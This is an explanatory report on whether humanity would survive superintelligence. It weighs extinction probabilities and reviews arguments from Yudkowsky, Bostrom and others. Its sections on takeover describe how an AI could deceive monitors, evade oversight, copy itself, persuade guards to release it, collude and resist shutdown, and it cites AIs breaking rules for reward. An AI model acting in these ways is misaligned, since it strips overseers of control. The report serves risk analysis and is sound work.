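# Would humanity long survive the arrival of superintelligence?

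## What superintelligence, stakes and survival mean here

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that substantially outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work, including science, strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built such a system yet. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued for about seventy-five years over what would happen to people if somebody did, and the heads of AI companies have recently joined the debate. Some participants argue that a superintelligence could be powerful enough that everyone's life would depend on its goals and on whether anyone could stop it. Some of them conclude only that human survival is not assured, while others expect extinction soon. Sceptics doubt that such a system is coming, or that intelligence alone would give it that kind of power.

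The definition goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. One old objection, discussed by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in *AI Survival Stories*, is that intelligence may not be a single quantity, in which case "more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning. A definition by tasks mostly avoids this problem, because a system that beats the best scientists at science and the best negotiators at negotiating qualifies whether or not the two skills reflect a single quantity.

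Cappelen and colleagues also point out that the danger might come before superintelligence. Millions of AIs with only human-level ability could be enough if they were in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. The researchers therefore write about "extremely powerful" AI, meaning AI with whatever capabilities it takes to threaten humanity's survival. This is a different threshold from superintelligence, so anyone who claims that superintelligence would cross it has to argue for that.

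In late 2026, AI is very near superintelligence in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the field's most famous open problem, which he found by working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checkers had accepted all of it. AI's ability to do ordinary office work is less settled. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. In October, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) argued in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians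 obsolete?* that impressive proofs do not show that AI can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without people. His objection is mostly about when superintelligence arrives, and much less about what would happen afterwards.

Stakes are how much people would gain or lose depending on how the arrival of superintelligence goes. They are separate from the chance that it goes badly. An airline passenger's life is at stake even on a flight that will almost certainly land safely. A person can therefore agree that superintelligence would put every human life at stake and still think most people would be fine.

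### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

In its plain sense, survival means that living humans persist as a population, but many writers on AI risk mean something more demanding. The word "doom" adds to the confusion, because researchers often exchange figures for p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, without agreeing on which catastrophes count. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate extinction from two other permanent losses: a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and disempowerment, in which people may be alive and even prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over the future. Cappelen and colleagues use different distinctions.

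| Outcome | What has happened | Do humans persist as a population? | Do Cappelen and colleagues count it as surviving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No living humans remain | No | No |
| Near-extinction | The population stays drastically reduced over thousands of years | Yes, in small numbers | No |
| Irreversible collapse | People live on but can never rebuild a viable civilisation | Yes | They do not list it separately |
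| Loss of autonomy | AI is so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | AI holds political power but leaves people much personal freedom | Yes | Yes |

The definitions conflict in the last two rows. If AI systems governed a healthy, comfortable population forever, leaving people plenty of freedom in private life but no say in where civilisation goes, humanity would have survived by Cappelen and colleagues' definition. Sienicki and Sienicki would call the same outcome permanent disempowerment and, if the loss drastically curtailed humanity's potential, an existential catastrophe. Neither definition is wrong, but probabilities based on the two would not be comparable.

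A takeover means that AI systems seize effectively all power against the wishes of the people who built them, whether or not they then let anyone live. Disempowerment can also happen without a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slow route in which people hand over one decision after another to systems that seem more reliable. Each step is reasonable, but by the end nobody has a realistic way to take the decisions back.

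Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even a very large disaster need not end in extinction, because people live scattered across the globe, some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, and some ways of adapting would outlast the institutions that a disaster destroyed. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, so a person who predicts extinction has to identify an additional mechanism that would reach the survivors. The survivors might be too few to sustain a population, but Sienicki and Sienicki treat that as a separate condition, which leads to extinction only with further assumptions about biology and the remaining technology. A claim that a collapse would be permanent also needs its own evidence, because a society that has not recovered after two centuries might still recover in the third.

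They put the accounting into a formula. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, $E$ the event that humanity ends in any of the three permanent losses, and $Q$ the chance of avoiding all three given that the catastrophe happens. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C).$$

The last term covers endings without a disaster, such as slow disempowerment. The choice of outcome can greatly change the estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the catastrophe has a 30% chance, and humanity would avoid all three permanent losses in 80% of such cases. The chance of a permanent loss through catastrophe is then 6%, and another 5% for slow disempowerment brings the total to 11%. Suppose also that people would avoid literal extinction in 95% of the catastrophes, and that extinction can come no other way. The chance of extinction is then 1.5%. Two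 people who agreed on all these numbers could report a p(doom) of either 11% or 1.5%, depending on whether they counted every outcome in the total or only extinction.

### How long is long

Any probability of survival needs to specify a period. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish avoiding extinction for a stated number of years from avoiding it forever. Cappelen and colleagues ask about the next few thousand years, while the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after superhuman intelligence appeared.

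If surviving "long" means surviving for months, the outcome depends almost entirely on the first system and the state of the world when it starts running, because there would be little time to notice a mistake, let alone fix it. If it means decades, governments and companies would have time to react, but people could also gradually lose influence. If it means centuries, people would also have to stay safe from every later generation of AI, including those that earlier AIs designed.

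Small risks add up over such periods. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. At a constant rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, 37% of surviving a thousand years and 5% of surviving three thousand. If the rate is constant, someone who thinks AI very unlikely to kill everyone this century might still expect humanity not to survive the span that Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. But the rate might not stay constant. The first years could be far more dangerous than the rest, or the risk might fall to almost nothing once people had safe systems.

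This report considers humanity's chances of long-term survival if superintelligence arrives, counting from its arrival. Public warnings usually count from today. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" above 10%. Such a figure takes into account the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence in those ten years. If the chance of its arrival were one half, and only a superintelligence could kill everyone, then a 10% risk overall would mean a 20% risk given arrival.

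### Alignment and control

Cappelen and colleagues list four ways humanity could survive. Science might hit a barrier that keeps AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. By the time a superintelligence exists, both have usually failed, and only the other two safeguards remain.

Alignment means that an AI has goals that its developers intended and that leave people safe. An aligned superintelligence may be able to kill everyone but would not try to. An AI that obeys an owner bent on mass murder is not aligned in this sense. An AI is misaligned when its goals seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Control, which Cappelen and colleagues call oversight, is people's ability to notice and stop a harmful AI, whatever its goals are. "Losing control" is also used more loosely to mean that AI governs, as in the table above, or just that nobody can switch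 a particular system off.

Either safeguard is enough if it works, which is why Cappelen and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. If alignment failed half the time, and control then failed in 40% of those cases, both would fail 20% of the time. But the 40% has to be the chance that control fails *against a misaligned AI*, which may be much higher than its general failure rate. An AI that is good at deception can use that skill both to pass as aligned in tests and to evade its monitors. The safeguards might even work against each other, since one reason Cappelen and colleagues give for expecting AI's goals to clash with ours is that humans plan to control it.

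A misaligned superintelligence would need a guard that worked for as long as it ran, while its abilities perhaps kept growing, whereas one that was aligned and stayed aligned would need none. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can understand, monitor and interrupt. They concede that nobody can measure the two on a common scale, and that a widening gap does not by itself mean that control has failed.

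### Where the claim comes from

Klainerman traces the extinction warning to a 1983 essay by Vinge, but the idea that machines might end up in charge is older. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), the mathematician Alan Turing questioned the common belief that people cannot make a machine think for them. He expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long and thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, though he did not predict extinction.

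In 1965, Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself intellectual work, and that the better machine could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI ability once AI does the research that improves AI. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who worry about extinction quote that proviso more often than the paper's opening, perhaps because the opening favours building the machine: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good saw a risk to human survival both in building such a machine and in failing to build one, and thought it more likely than not that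 somebody would build one before 2000.

Vinge was less optimistic, predicting in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that "the human era" would end shortly after. An arrival before 2005 or after 2030 would be a surprise, Vinge wrote. Physical extinction was possible, and maybe not the scariest outcome. Vinge also doubted that confinement or built-in rules would keep people safe. Vinge argued that a confined mind running a million times faster than the people guarding it would persuade them to release it. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it weaker than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. These are arguments by analogy, and Vinge did not estimate how likely extinction was.

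In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that once a superintelligence existed, humanity's survival would depend on its goals. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the book, our fate would depend on the machine just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, although humans would have the advantage of making the first move. Bostrom's claim is compatible with a good outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later took the much stronger position that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies.

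On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading AI scientists and the heads of the main AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The sentence gives no probability or date, which probably made it easier to sign. Its organisers wanted to show how many experts took the risk seriously, and they succeeded. A later statement went further. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that more than 1,000 experts and public figures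 had asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public supports it.

Most of the public first encountered the argument in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts about it reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

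The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition in July asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned the day before Coxon resigned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI.

Critics called the warnings hype, meant to raise the companies' valuations and invite rules that favour incumbents. The Pentagon also rejected them, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Coxon probably wasn't trying to help the company, since Coxon was leaving and accusing it of recklessness. That motive is harder to rule out for people who stayed. Even sincere warnings could be wrong, and Axios conceded that outsiders cannot check warnings this vague.

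The warnings also described different outcomes. Coxon and Hubinger spoke of AI killing everyone. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, expected people to lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment. He thought that in that case "most people could die". If most people died and the rest lived on, humanity would still have survived in the plain sense, even though this would be one of the worst events in history.

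## How the argument runs from extreme stakes to uncertain survival

The case for doubting that people would survive superintelligence fits into four lines:

1. A superintelligence could end humanity.
2. If it could, people survive only if it does not choose to, or if they can stop it.
3. Nothing guarantees that it would not choose to, and nothing guarantees that people could stop it.
4. So human survival is not assured.

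"Choosing to" has to cover an AI that takes a course that harms people as a by-product, for instance by using up resources they need, even if it has nothing against anyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry most about this kind of AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

There is a small gap between lines 3 and 4, because an AI's goals and people's control over it might each be unreliable and yet never fail together. Similarly, a person who sometimes forgets their umbrella and sometimes forgets their raincoat can still stay dry if they never forget both on the same day. So line 3 has to mean that both safeguards could fail at once. This is an extra claim, though it is easy to believe, since skill at deception would help an AI get past both.

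The argument becomes more useful with probabilities in it:

$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{could}) \times P(\text{would} \mid \text{could}) \times P(\text{unstopped} \mid \text{could and would})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that a superintelligence would have the means to end humanity, a 10% chance that it would use them if it had them, and a 50% chance that nobody could stop it if it did. The chance that it ends humanity is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045, or 4.5%. Cappelen and colleagues also multiply conditional probabilities, but they use four layers because they count the chance that nobody ever builds such an AI. The formula here assumes that somebody has built one, and it leaves out some routes to disaster, such as a nuclear war between countries racing to build a superintelligence first.

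### From "not guaranteed" to "everyone dies"

People draw at least three different conclusions from this argument and often shift between them. The table gives illustrative values that would support each conclusion.

| Conclusion | Could | Would | Unstopped | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival is not guaranteed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Survival is in serious doubt | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% |
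| Humanity would not long survive | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 95% |

Given the stakes, survival is not guaranteed as long as none of the factors is zero, and many people who call themselves sceptics would grant that much.

Serious doubt about humanity's survival requires evidence about what goals AI systems will pursue and how well people can restrain them, which the size of the possible loss does not provide.

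A person has to be nearly certain of every step to conclude that humanity would not long survive. If they give one of the three steps a probability of 50%, the conclusion can be at most 50% likely, however sure they are of the other two. The word "long" adds a claim about timing, because the conclusion would be false if an AI waited ten thousand years to wipe out humanity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, defend the strongest version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes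 a slightly softer claim, that extinction is "the expected outcome" under the same condition.

The condition in Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is easy to overlook. They do not think that a superintelligence would kill everyone however people built it. As Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, they even seem to favour building one eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. They also do not forecast that everyone will die, since governments might heed their call to ban the research, or companies might fail to build a superintelligence.

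But if the condition holds, Yudkowsky and Soares are extremely confident that AI would wipe out humanity. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, guesses that MIRI puts the probability at around 95 to 99%. To reach even 95%, the three factors would have to average about 98%. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them line by line, so they cannot choose what the systems end up wanting. They conclude that a mind with alien wants and a vast strategic advantage would have little use for people and could easily remove them.

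### What the book has to assume

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reviewer has argued with Yudkowsky for years and agrees with about half of the book. According to the review, the book defends three premises at length: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. These premises correspond to the three factors in the formula, each with a value close to 1. The reviewer accepts the premise about power but was uncertain, both before and after reading the book, whether people could shape an AI's wants well enough.

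The reviewer also says the book relies on two premises it barely argues for. One is that nobody will soon be able to build an AI smarter than humans without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. If this is false, people could have a superintelligence that answers questions about cancer and clean energy and has no goals beyond that, and the "would" factor might be very small. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about this premise.

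MIRI has argued elsewhere that an AI can't do the most important tasks without some degree of goal-directedness. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* relies on very different intuitions about which tasks those are, and admits that neither side can do much better than trade comparisons. Even if its view is right, a harmless question-answerer protects people only if companies are content to stop there, and they are not. The Argument points out that companies want "AI employees" that can act on their own in any role a human employee could fill.

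The other unstated premise is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. This mostly supports the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it also affects the forecast, because people who received a clear warning in time might abandon the dangerous techniques. Kraus objects that the book sometimes assumes society will sleepwalk into superintelligence. In the book's three-chapter story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. The extinction warning reached a huge audience in September 2026, before anybody had built a superintelligence, so Kraus was right that people would notice, but it is much less clear whether noticing leads to protection.

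Waiting is also less useful if AI improves in a sudden leap. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* describes the intelligence explosion as probably the most controversial premise among people who worry about superintelligence, and as essential to MIRI's account of why a superintelligence's values would end up so alien. Kraus suspects that a similar assumption explains why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and the first one that could kill everyone, and therefore think people get only one chance. If progress were smoother, each generation of AI might help researchers make the next one safe.

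### What the stakes add to the probability

As with the airline passenger, learning that everyone's life depends on a superintelligence makes a given chance of disaster matter more but does not raise it. A 4.5% chance of losing everyone is an emergency, though the same chance of losing a chess game is nothing to worry about.

This is why Rendall and colleagues can argue that even someone who thinks the fears are "probably unfounded" would be foolish to ignore the danger. This advice is compatible with a low probability of extinction, so it is a mistake to conclude from it that extinction must be likely.

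The stakes can still change the probability indirectly, by changing what people do. Airlines check their planes carefully because lives are at stake. With superintelligence, high stakes could easily make disaster more likely instead, because the prize is as extreme as the danger. Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States and China both place enormous value on building it first, they will have less time to work on alignment and will divert money and researchers from safety.

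Power is different because it both enlarges the loss and makes it more likely. When an ordinary program does harm, someone can switch it off, a competitor can replace it, or a court can order its owner to stop. These checks all rely on the program being weaker than the people around it. A superintelligence might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues compare trying to control one that was determined to resist with small children trying to control an adult. If that is right, great power raises both the "could" factor and the "unstopped" factor.

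Extreme power does not by itself make the AI more hostile. Suppose a superintelligence could certainly end humanity and nobody could stop it. The first and last factors would then be 1, and the chance of loss would equal the chance that the AI would choose to end humanity. With the 10% from the earlier example, the risk would rise from 4.5% to 10%. So showing only that a superintelligence would have this much power establishes that survival depends on its goals, but not that humanity is likely to die.

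### Whether the definition contains the conclusion

In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Neil Chilson accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence, which is the work of predicting and steering the world. If intelligence includes steering, Chilson argues, then any sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that shapes the world, and the alignment problem becomes a tautology instead of a hypothesis about how certain machines might behave. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without clearing the traffic.

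Yudkowsky and Soares explain in an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, that they describe intelligence by what it does, much as a physicist might call both a rocket and a hamster in a wheel engines because each turns other energy into motion. They also argue that prediction overlaps with steering, because predicting the physical world well can require running experiments. Chilson replies that this shows only that a system unable to act will make some predictions less accurately. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate, but it still would not control the weather.

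Chilson is right that nobody can learn what a machine will do from a definition. That includes the definition of superintelligence used here, which already assumes some ability to steer because it covers strategy and persuasion. We can avoid the word by asking whether anyone will build a system that plans and acts in the world better than the best people do. That is a factual question, and an argument about the meaning of "intelligence" would not deter a company that was trying to build such a system.

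Chilson's answer to the factual question is weaker. He writes that language models cannot act and do not optimise toward goals, and that in AI agents the parts that set goals and plan are ordinary, interpretable software. But developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and Rendall and colleagues cite evidence of AIs that knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them in order to get the reward. So at least some of the steering comes from training. None of this shows what a superintelligence would steer towards, and the definition doesn't specify it either.

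### Who has to prove what

Chilson also says that Yudkowsky and Soares make an extraordinary claim, which requires extraordinary evidence, but offer a chain of thought experiments instead. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately reverse this demand by asking sceptics to explain how humanity would survive. They argue that people who dismiss stories of destruction as speculative usually rely on a story of survival that is just as speculative and that nobody has examined.

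The chances of survival and loss add up to 100%, so neither side can win the argument by choosing which one to estimate. But the choice does affect how easy it is to fool oneself. If somebody breaks the disaster into a dozen steps and gives each an 80% chance, the total comes to about 7%, which looks reassuring. That figure may be too low, because many of the steps might be nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened, and several routes might lead to the same disaster.

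Alexander thinks the reasonable objection is of this kind. Smarter-than-human AI may take a long time to arrive, then more time to spread through the economy, then more time to overcome people's head start, so that the danger is a century away and better alignment methods come first. He replies that it is hard to choose probabilities that put the chance of the full nightmare within the next decade below 5 to 10%. He bases that figure on judgement rather than a model. He puts his own p(doom) below 25%.

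Alexander also discusses why people who hear such figures do nothing. He argues that most of us have a rule of thumb against acting on speculative disasters. When we hear that falling sperm counts or dying insects might threaten civilisation, we carry on, even though we can't be 90% sure the claim is wrong. Without the rule, we would have upended society dozens of times over disasters that never came, and fear of overpopulation did lead to the forced sterilisation of millions. But following the same rule also meant not worrying about COVID while it was still confined to China. Alexander thinks AI deserves an exception, partly because a superintelligence would be so hard to deal with once it had arrived, but he concedes that he has no conclusive argument for this.

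Some sceptics ask for a precise description of the threat before they take it seriously. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being improbable.

Stronger claims should require stronger evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence that every factor is close to 1, and Kraus seems right that nobody yet knows enough about how hard alignment is, or whether a misaligned AI would succeed, to show this. Anyone who calls the danger negligible needs strong evidence too. To get the chance of loss below one in a thousand while keeping the 90% for "could", they might need to show that only 1% of superintelligences would turn on people and that people would stop nine out of ten of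 those. It is hard to see what evidence available today could support numbers like these. Claiming only that survival is not assured requires by far the least evidence.

### The stakes of not building it

Yudkowsky argues that if a plane had a 50-50 chance of crashing, people would ground it before running tests. His argument assumes that staying on the ground is safe.

In 1965, Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good believed that people faced so many looming problems, including the nuclear arms race and pollution, that only better thinking could save them. He had already seen machines help people through a crisis at Bletchley Park, where he worked with Turing and early computers helped defeat Germany. But in 1998 he changed his mind, and wrote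 in a biographical note for an award ceremony that he suspected "extinction" should replace "survival", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. He thought the stakes were as high as before, but now doubted that people could stay in charge.

How much risk would the benefits justify? Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats this as a problem in economics. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by $g$ = 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a chance $\delta$ of killing everyone. Society should go on using the AI until

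$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta},$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and an average person consumes around $40,000. As people get richer, $v$ rises. They have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another pay rise, so eventually the gamble stops being worth it.

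If $\delta$ is 1%, the AI should run until $v$ reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With logarithmic utility, it loses its appeal slowly, and society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, it loses its appeal faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer at a 4% risk. If $\delta$ is 2%, then $g/\delta$ is only 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both annual risks, but such a small change in this unknown number can move the answer from 40 years to zero.

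Jones also considers a single, immediate gamble, in which the prospect of longer lives justifies taking more risk than the prospect of more money. For 10% growth alone, people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 should accept an extinction risk of at most about 5% or 2%, respectively, and even infinite consumption raises this only to 7% or 3%. But if the AI also halved death rates, so that people lived 200 years instead of 100, they should accept between 25% and 30%. This is because extra consumption soon adds little to a rich person's wellbeing, whereas extra years of life are directly comparable with the years that extinction would take away.

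Bostrom takes this reasoning much further. He thinks that comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette is a mistake, and that it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and one could equally maintain, he writes, that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Suppose that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400. If $x$ is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises their life expectancy whenever

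$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which means whenever $x$ is below about 97%.

That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would fall to 33%. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would bet their remaining years on a coin flip that either doubled them or ended them, and his later models allow for this caution. They also allow for waiting, and in many of them the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers would learn most about safety once they had the real system to study. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent".

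Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk, and that judging which timeline is best overall would require considering other factors. Humanity's survival, however, also depends on future generations. If nobody builds a superintelligence, everyone now alive will probably die within about a century, but their descendants will carry on. If somebody builds one and it goes wrong, neither they nor any descendants will survive. A 97% chance of extinction might be a good bet for a patient with a month to live, even though humanity would probably not survive it.

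Good's original argument does not have this problem, because he was worried about humanity as a whole. Suppose other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that a superintelligence would permanently end all of them if it didn't kill everyone on arrival. With the earlier 4.5% risk that it would, building it would improve humanity's chances of survival over any period longer than about 46 years. If the other dangers came to only 0.01% a year, the threshold would be about 460 years. At that rate, a ten-year delay would add about 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk from the other dangers, so it would be worthwhile if safety research in that time could bring the 4.5% down to 4%.

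## Whether a superintelligence could overpower and kill everyone

The "could" factor in the formula combines two abilities. One is taking power, which means getting into a position where people can no longer stop or replace the AI. The other is killing every human being, including people in mountain villages, on remote islands and at Antarctic research stations. An AI might have one ability without the other. Conquerors have often ruled whole countries without killing most of the inhabitants, and plagues have killed enormous numbers of people without anyone taking power.

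To disempower humanity permanently, a superintelligence would only need to be able to take power. To cause extinction, it would also need to be able to kill everyone, though it could do so long after taking power. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that a superintelligence would almost certainly have both abilities, whereas the claim that survival is not assured requires only a modest chance that it would have both.

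### Where the power would come from

Kraus summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's list of the advantages a machine could have over people. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about nine hours. It could also hold far more in memory and copy itself in minutes. A company with an AI that does a job well can run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas raising and training another surgeon takes decades.

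Copies of a single AI might also coordinate unusually well, because they might share a goal and have little reason to betray one another. Human conspiracies often fail because the members want different things or somebody talks. But copies with different instructions could work against each other, and the AIs of rival companies might not cooperate at all. Kraus notes that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist before the first full superintelligence, and that they might not want any single agent to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer those agents either, so the agents could collude and leave humans out. Kraus answers that alignment may not have to be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale. If so, a large population of AIs could be one of humanity's better defences.

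Computer skills could turn these advantages into resources. Software runs banks, factories, power grids and most communication, so an AI that was good enough at breaking into computers could get money, hardware and a place to run where its owners couldn't reach it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged present systems incapable of making humanity lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble the behavior people fear. Nearly everything on the list is a skill, and a superintelligence would by definition have most human skills and more. The exception is access, which also depends on how well people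 secure their systems.

Superhuman ability might not be necessary for a takeover. The millions of human-level AIs that Cappelen and colleagues worry about would already hold the important positions, so they would only need to stop taking orders at roughly the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. This kind of takeover requires less ability, but people would first have to hand over the positions, whereas a superintelligence that started with only a data centre would have to gain them itself.

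Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity easily, as a modern army would defeat a cavalry regiment from 1825. The contest is less one-sided than this comparison suggests, because a modern army wins with aircraft, shells and fuel, which take an entire industrial economy to produce. A new superintelligence would have better ideas, but humans would still own the factories. It would have to get people to work for it or build factories of its own.

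### Persuading people

Experiments have tested persuasion more directly than most of the other routes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested persuasion on 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

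In a later experiment with real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since had eight hours of coaching. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied to them, which weakens the hope that people would see through a deceptive AI.

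But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. The participants were also volunteers in a paid survey who had little to lose, and giving pennies to a famous charity is very different from giving a stranger the keys to a data centre.

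In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor anticipated this difference. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They objected that an earlier test had asked people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. The same objection applies to the £1 bonus, so the new results do not refute their prediction. But the prediction now depends heavily on the words "against their own interests".

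How much the fading matters depends on what the AI needs. To win over a country, it would have to make lasting changes in millions of people's views, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms can restrict access and people have limited attention. To get out of a locked computer, it might need only one person to agree to one request, and it would already be out if that person changed their mind five months later. The experiments did not test this kind of persuasion.

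### Science that has to wait for experiments

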